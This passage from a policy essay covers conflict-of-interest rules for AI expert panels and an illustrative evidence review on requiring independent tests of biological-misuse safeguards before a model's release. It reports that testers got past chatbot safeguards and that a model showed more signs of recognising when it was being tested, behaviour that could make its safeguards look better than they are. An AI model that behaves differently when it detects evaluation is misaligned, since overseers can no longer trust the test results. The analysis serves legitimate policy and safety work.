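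Biased votes do not necessarily change the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of these committees from 2001 to 2004. Excluding advisers with conflicts of interest would have made many votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority. The study could not measure whether those advisers had persuaded their colleagues during the discussion, and recusing them only from the vote would not prevent that.

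Strict exclusion can also leave a body short of advisers. A 2007 law limited how many exemptions the regulator could give to advisers with conflicts. The regulator had trouble filling seats, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. A sensible rule would therefore be strictest about ties to the company whose product is under review, especially paid advisory work, and more lenient about old research grants.

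### Ties to AI companies

The EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to publish a declaration of interests. The UN panel requires its members to disclose conflicts and allows no more than two from the same organisation or country, but does not bar company employees.

Suppose three people could help assess the virus filter. An engineer designed it and left the developer six months ago, but still owns shares. A tester runs an organisation that examines the developer's models before release. A professor of virology receives free computing time from a rival developer. Under the UN's rules, all three could take part if they disclosed these ties. The EU's rule would presumably exclude the engineer while she held the shares, but the Act does not define independence precisely enough to settle the other two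 cases.

Independence is hardest to secure for experts who test developers' models, because a developer may be able to end the access their work depends on, even if it pays them nothing. Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models before release, sits on the EU panel. Excluding everyone with such access would remove many of the people who know how to find dangerous behaviour. The AI Office could reduce the dependence by using its own legal powers to give testers access, so that they would not lose their next project over a critical report.

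The drug evidence is of limited use in the professor's case. Ties to several drug companies may balance out, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. An adviser paid by one of them could benefit if the panel restricted another, or could go easy on a rival in the hope that the panel would treat every company leniently. Recusal rules therefore have to cover ties to the developer's direct competitors as well as to the developer under review.

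The EU panel can have a strict rule because the Commission can compel developers to hand over documents. The panel could also question the engineer who designed the filter as a witness, then ask her to leave, as vaccine committees do with manufacturers. It would then get most of her knowledge without giving her a vote. The UN panel cannot demand information, so it benefits more from having members who work in companies. Including them is also less risky there, since the panel does not give verdicts on individual products. Even so, it should probably not let company employees draft the passages about their own employer's models.

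Banning company ties would not make a panel neutral. Academics without industry money may depend on government grants or on the few philanthropic funders that support much AI safety research. Some have also argued publicly for or against regulation for years. Members should declare these interests too, and the panel should include people who disagree about the size of the risk. But, as the judge reasoned in the ACIP case, a balance of opinions does not make up for a lack of expertise. A panel on the virus filter would still need members who know how viruses grow and how users get past filters.

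## What would a review of one AI safety question look like?

The virus filter in the earlier examples is imaginary, but developers already put similar filters on their most capable models. A government might therefore ask its advisory body whether to require tested safeguards against biological misuse before a developer releases such a model. The review below is an illustration, not the work of an official body. A real panel would set its protocol before reading any studies, search for them systematically and have several people grade them separately. None of that happened here, so the grades show how the method works rather than what a panel would conclude.

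### The protocol

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models that outscore the average expert on an agreed virology test |
| Intervention | A legal duty to pass an independent test of the safeguards before release |
| Comparison | Current practice, in which developers decide whether and how to test |
| Critical outcomes | Whether the model helps people make a dangerous virus; how often determined users get past the safeguards |
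| Other outcomes | Legitimate research that the safeguards block; cost and delay |
| Evidence | Public studies and reports up to 2 December 2026, starting with trials on people |
| Grading | GRADE, with separate grades for the danger and the safeguards |

If the panel compared the legal duty with no safeguards, it would credit the law with protection that some developers already provide. The protocol also uses an outside test to decide which models the law covers, because a developer could otherwise escape the duty by giving its own model a low rating.

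A panel should grade the evidence about the danger separately from the evidence about the safeguards, because one may be good and the other poor. It could be sure that a filter blocks nearly every harmful request and still not know whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

### How dangerous are the models without safeguards?

The best evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted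 tasks that together model the production of a virus.

In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the first rate to the second could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate, that range runs from about 5 fewer successes per 100 people with models to about 11 more.

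Other results were more favourable to the models. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the planned analysis, but a panel should give it less weight because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results.

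Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems a little too confident for the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

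The trial starts at high certainty under GRADE. The risk of bias doesn't seem serious, since the researchers registered their plan in advance and the assessors did not know who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

The trial loses one level for imprecision because only nine people completed the core tasks. It loses two more for indirectness. All the participants were novices, whereas a government would also worry about people with some training. The researchers supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, which matters more because the result is reassuring. The final grade is very low, though a panel that took off only one level for indirectness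 could grade the evidence low.

A later study gives reason to doubt that the result applies to newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one core task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models requested the correct materials, but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could work. The models had often given bad advice, and they made mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make.

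If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for people with a workable plan was 41 per cent. The others might not have done equally well with better advice, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis weakens the argument that manual skill will keep protecting the public as models improve.

Studies of computer-based tasks show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5 per cent with only the internet and 17 per cent with models, so even the novices with models got most answers wrong. Even if this evidence started with a high rating, it would drop two levels because answering questions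 on a computer is so different from making a virus.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices apparently weren't getting the best out of the models, so a future model that takes less skill to prompt could help them more, even with no more knowledge of virology.

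Developers have also published their own findings. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, and a lighter version called Sol as "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This is one level below "Critical", the top of OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate sections, which makes it easier to grade each on its own.

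Outsiders cannot repeat some of the tests in the card. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that asks the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Keeping the experiments private ensures that the model cannot have seen the answers in training, but it also means a panel has to take the score on trust. The test also measures general research skill, which would help a vaccine developer as well as a terrorist.

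OpenAI's commercial interests could bias the rating in either direction. A high rating obliges the company to pay for safeguards and may put off customers, so it has a reason to rate its models too low. But a high rating might also help the company by giving it a reputation for powerful models or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. The panel should therefore treat the rating as a reason to commission an independent test, and grade it as very low-certainty evidence until that test is done.

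| Evidence on the danger | Result | Main reasons for a lower grade | Certainty about current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by Hong and colleagues | 5.2% succeeded with models, 6.6% without | Nine successes; only novices; models from mid-2025 | Very low |
| Reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues | 29 people had a workable plan, not 56 | New categories chosen after the trial | Very low |
| Computer study by Zhang | 4.16 times as accurate with models | No laboratory work | Low at most |
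| Virology test | Models score 55–61%, experts 22% | No human user and no laboratory work | Very low |
| OpenAI's rating | "High" | Interested party; nobody outside has repeated all the tests | Very low |

These three sources are not fully independent. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models, wrote the virology test, took part in the computer study and carried out the reanalysis with the think tank RAND. Its work may well be sound, but a panel should not count agreement among the three as three separate confirmations. Overall, the evidence suggests that current models may help novices substantially, but this is very uncertain.

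### Do the safeguards work?

SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with all safeguards on, with the separate biological filters off, and with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With all safeguards on, the model refused every request in one set of harmful tasks. It should still have refused with the filters off, as earlier models had, but an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests. SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused them all.

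This is good evidence that an independent test can find a fault in time for the developer to fix it, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. The fault was less alarming than it looks from the 2.1 per cent figure, because the filters would still have stopped these requests. It would have mattered if someone had got around the filters or OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer.

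A fixed set of requests cannot show what a determined user would achieve. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that specialists who test chatbots told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. Users had sometimes got past the restrictions with well-known tricks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The interviews show that safeguards sometimes failed in early 2026, but they don't settle whether the answers would enable harm. In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

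In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted what both models refuse after finding that they had become easier to trick. In OpenAI's tests, Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. If a model behaves more cautiously in tests than in ordinary use, the results will make its safeguards look better than they are.

Nobody has measured whether safeguards prevent attacks, and biological attacks are so rare that a direct study is hardly possible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that this is why well-informed people still disagree about the size of the danger.

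The evidence on drawbacks is no better. Some scientists told the New York Times that tighter restrictions could slow medical research, but they gave no figures. Developers may be able to reduce any slowdown by giving approved researchers more freedom. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards.

| Claim about the safeguards | Certainty | Reason |
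|---|---|---|
| They block straightforward harmful requests | Moderate | Complete refusal in an independent test, but of one model on one set of tasks |
| Independent testing can find a fault before release | High | It did so with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Determined users rarely get past them | Very low | Testers have got past some, and nobody knows the rate |
| They reduce the number of attacks | No direct evidence | Attacks are too rare to study |
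| They place little burden on researchers | Very low | Opinions, without measurements |
| A legal duty works better than current practice | No direct evidence | Nobody has compared the two |

The last row matters most for the government's decision. OpenAI let SecureBio test its model without any such law, so the example supports testing more than a legal duty. A duty would help most where a developer would otherwise refuse a test or ignore the results.

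### A draft brief

An official would need all this on half a page. The draft below leaves out the recommendation, because the same findings could support several.

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the government require an independent test of biological-misuse safeguards before a highly capable AI model is released? |
| The danger | Current models may help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work (very low certainty). The only large trial found no clear effect, but it used models from 2025 and only nine people succeeded. |
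| The safeguards | They block straightforward requests (moderate certainty). We do not know how often determined users get past them. |
| The test | Testing can find faults in time to fix them (high certainty). We do not know whether a legal duty would work better than voluntary testing. |
| Costs | A test of one model took 18 days. Nobody has measured how much legitimate research the safeguards block. |
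| If you do nothing | Developers may release models with whatever safeguards they choose. |
| Main disagreement | How much delay and lost research to accept for protection against a severe but uncertain danger |
| Most useful new evidence | A larger trial with current models, including people with some laboratory training |

The brief should also mention measures besides safeguards on the models, perhaps in an annex. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and suggests several layers, including checks on the materials an attacker would need. Homeland Security Newswire lists a Science article on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. If such checks work well, safeguards on the models add less protection.

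### Three defensible outcomes

A panel could conditionally recommend the duty. The government would usually require a test, but would exempt small updates that change neither the model's biological abilities nor its safeguards. The argument for the duty is that the test takes weeks, developers can run it while they prepare the launch, and nobody can undo an outbreak. This argument is strongest for models that people can download, because the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies later. Critics could fairly object that the evidence for the danger is graded very low and that the duty might mostly produce paperwork for companies that already test. The panel would have to believe that protection against a danger it cannot measure justifies the delay and some blocked research.

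Another option is a requirement that lapses after, say, 18 months unless new trials justify renewing it. This would suit a panel that wants the precaution but fears that a poor test could become permanent. The option depends on a trial that can settle the question, and a repeat of the 2025 trial might not be large enough. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 per cent, but only about 83 in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points.

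The government should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect would justify keeping the rule. METR (2026), a testing organisation that took part in the trial, uses 15 points as an example of a result that would clarify the policy implications. A trial of roughly the original size could detect an effect that large. But if the government would also keep the rule after a mere doubling, it would have to pay for a trial four times as large. The rule should specify what happens if the trial is late or inconclusive, since the duty would otherwise lapse for no good reason.

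The panel could also abstain because nobody has compared a legal duty with current practice. It would have to name the evidence it needs and who can supply it. Developers could provide records showing which faults testers found before release, what the companies did about them, and how many legitimate biology requests their filters blocked. A government testing institute could run a trial that compares current models with safeguards, the same models without them, and the internet alone. Abstaining makes sense if the panel thinks endorsing a rule on such weak evidence would do more damage than going some months without the rule.

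| Outcome | The judgement behind it | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional recommendation | Delay and some blocked research are worth accepting | Developers must test, with exemptions |
| Time-limited requirement | The precaution is worthwhile, but a permanent rule needs better evidence | Developers must test until the rule lapses |
| Abstention with an evidence request | The panel should not endorse a rule without evidence that it improves on current practice | Developers choose, unless the law already requires a test |

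As with the virus filter, the effect of abstaining depends on the default. A panel worried mainly about its credibility might therefore abstain in a country that already requires a test, but not in one that doesn't.

On this evidence, the time-limited requirement seems the best of the three options for a country without a duty. Testing is fairly quick, the rule is easy to end, and the requirement would produce information about faults that nobody now collects. This recommendation depends on the government funding the trial at the same time. If it won't, it would be more honest to make a conditional recommendation with a fixed review date than to propose a temporary rule pending a study that nobody has commissioned.

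### Can the review keep up with new models?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the card for GPT-6.2 came out 75 days later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which probably lengthened the gap. In between, the company published cards for the life-science model and, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to its lighter models. Other companies were also releasing models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* compares GPT-6.2 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

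| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to the final report |
| Gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days |
| WHO's rapid advice | 1 week to 3 months |
| WHO's formal recommendations | 3 to 8 months |
| The 2025 trial | 8 weeks in the laboratory, and nearly 8 months from the first session to the paper |

A formal review that began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would have finished after GPT-6.2 replaced that model. The trial took even longer. According to METR, it took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it ran. A panel that started from scratch with each model would almost always be advising on an old one.

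But most of the work does not depend on the particular model. The panel could write the protocol once, keep a living review of the published studies and train people to grade new ones. It could also agree in advance on how much delay and blocked research is acceptable, which is the judgement most likely to hold up a meeting. The government could negotiate access to unreleased models before anyone needed it, and have members declare their interests every year.

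METR proposes running trials about every six months and using the results to check the quicker computer tests, which developers would still run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, and adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. METR accepts that this schedule works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

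For each new model, the panel would then only have to find out what had changed, commission a test of the safeguards, check whether the result altered any grade, and decide whether its advice still applied. If the test took about as long as SecureBio's, all this might take four or five weeks. That fits within a 75-day gap, provided the developer gives access before release. If the developer gave access only on launch day, the first month of public use would pass without advice.

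Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to run the standing trials between reviews, since part of its job is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the money for a lab that might test their own models. A panel would need to know who chooses the tests and whether a company can delay publication before relying on the lab's results.
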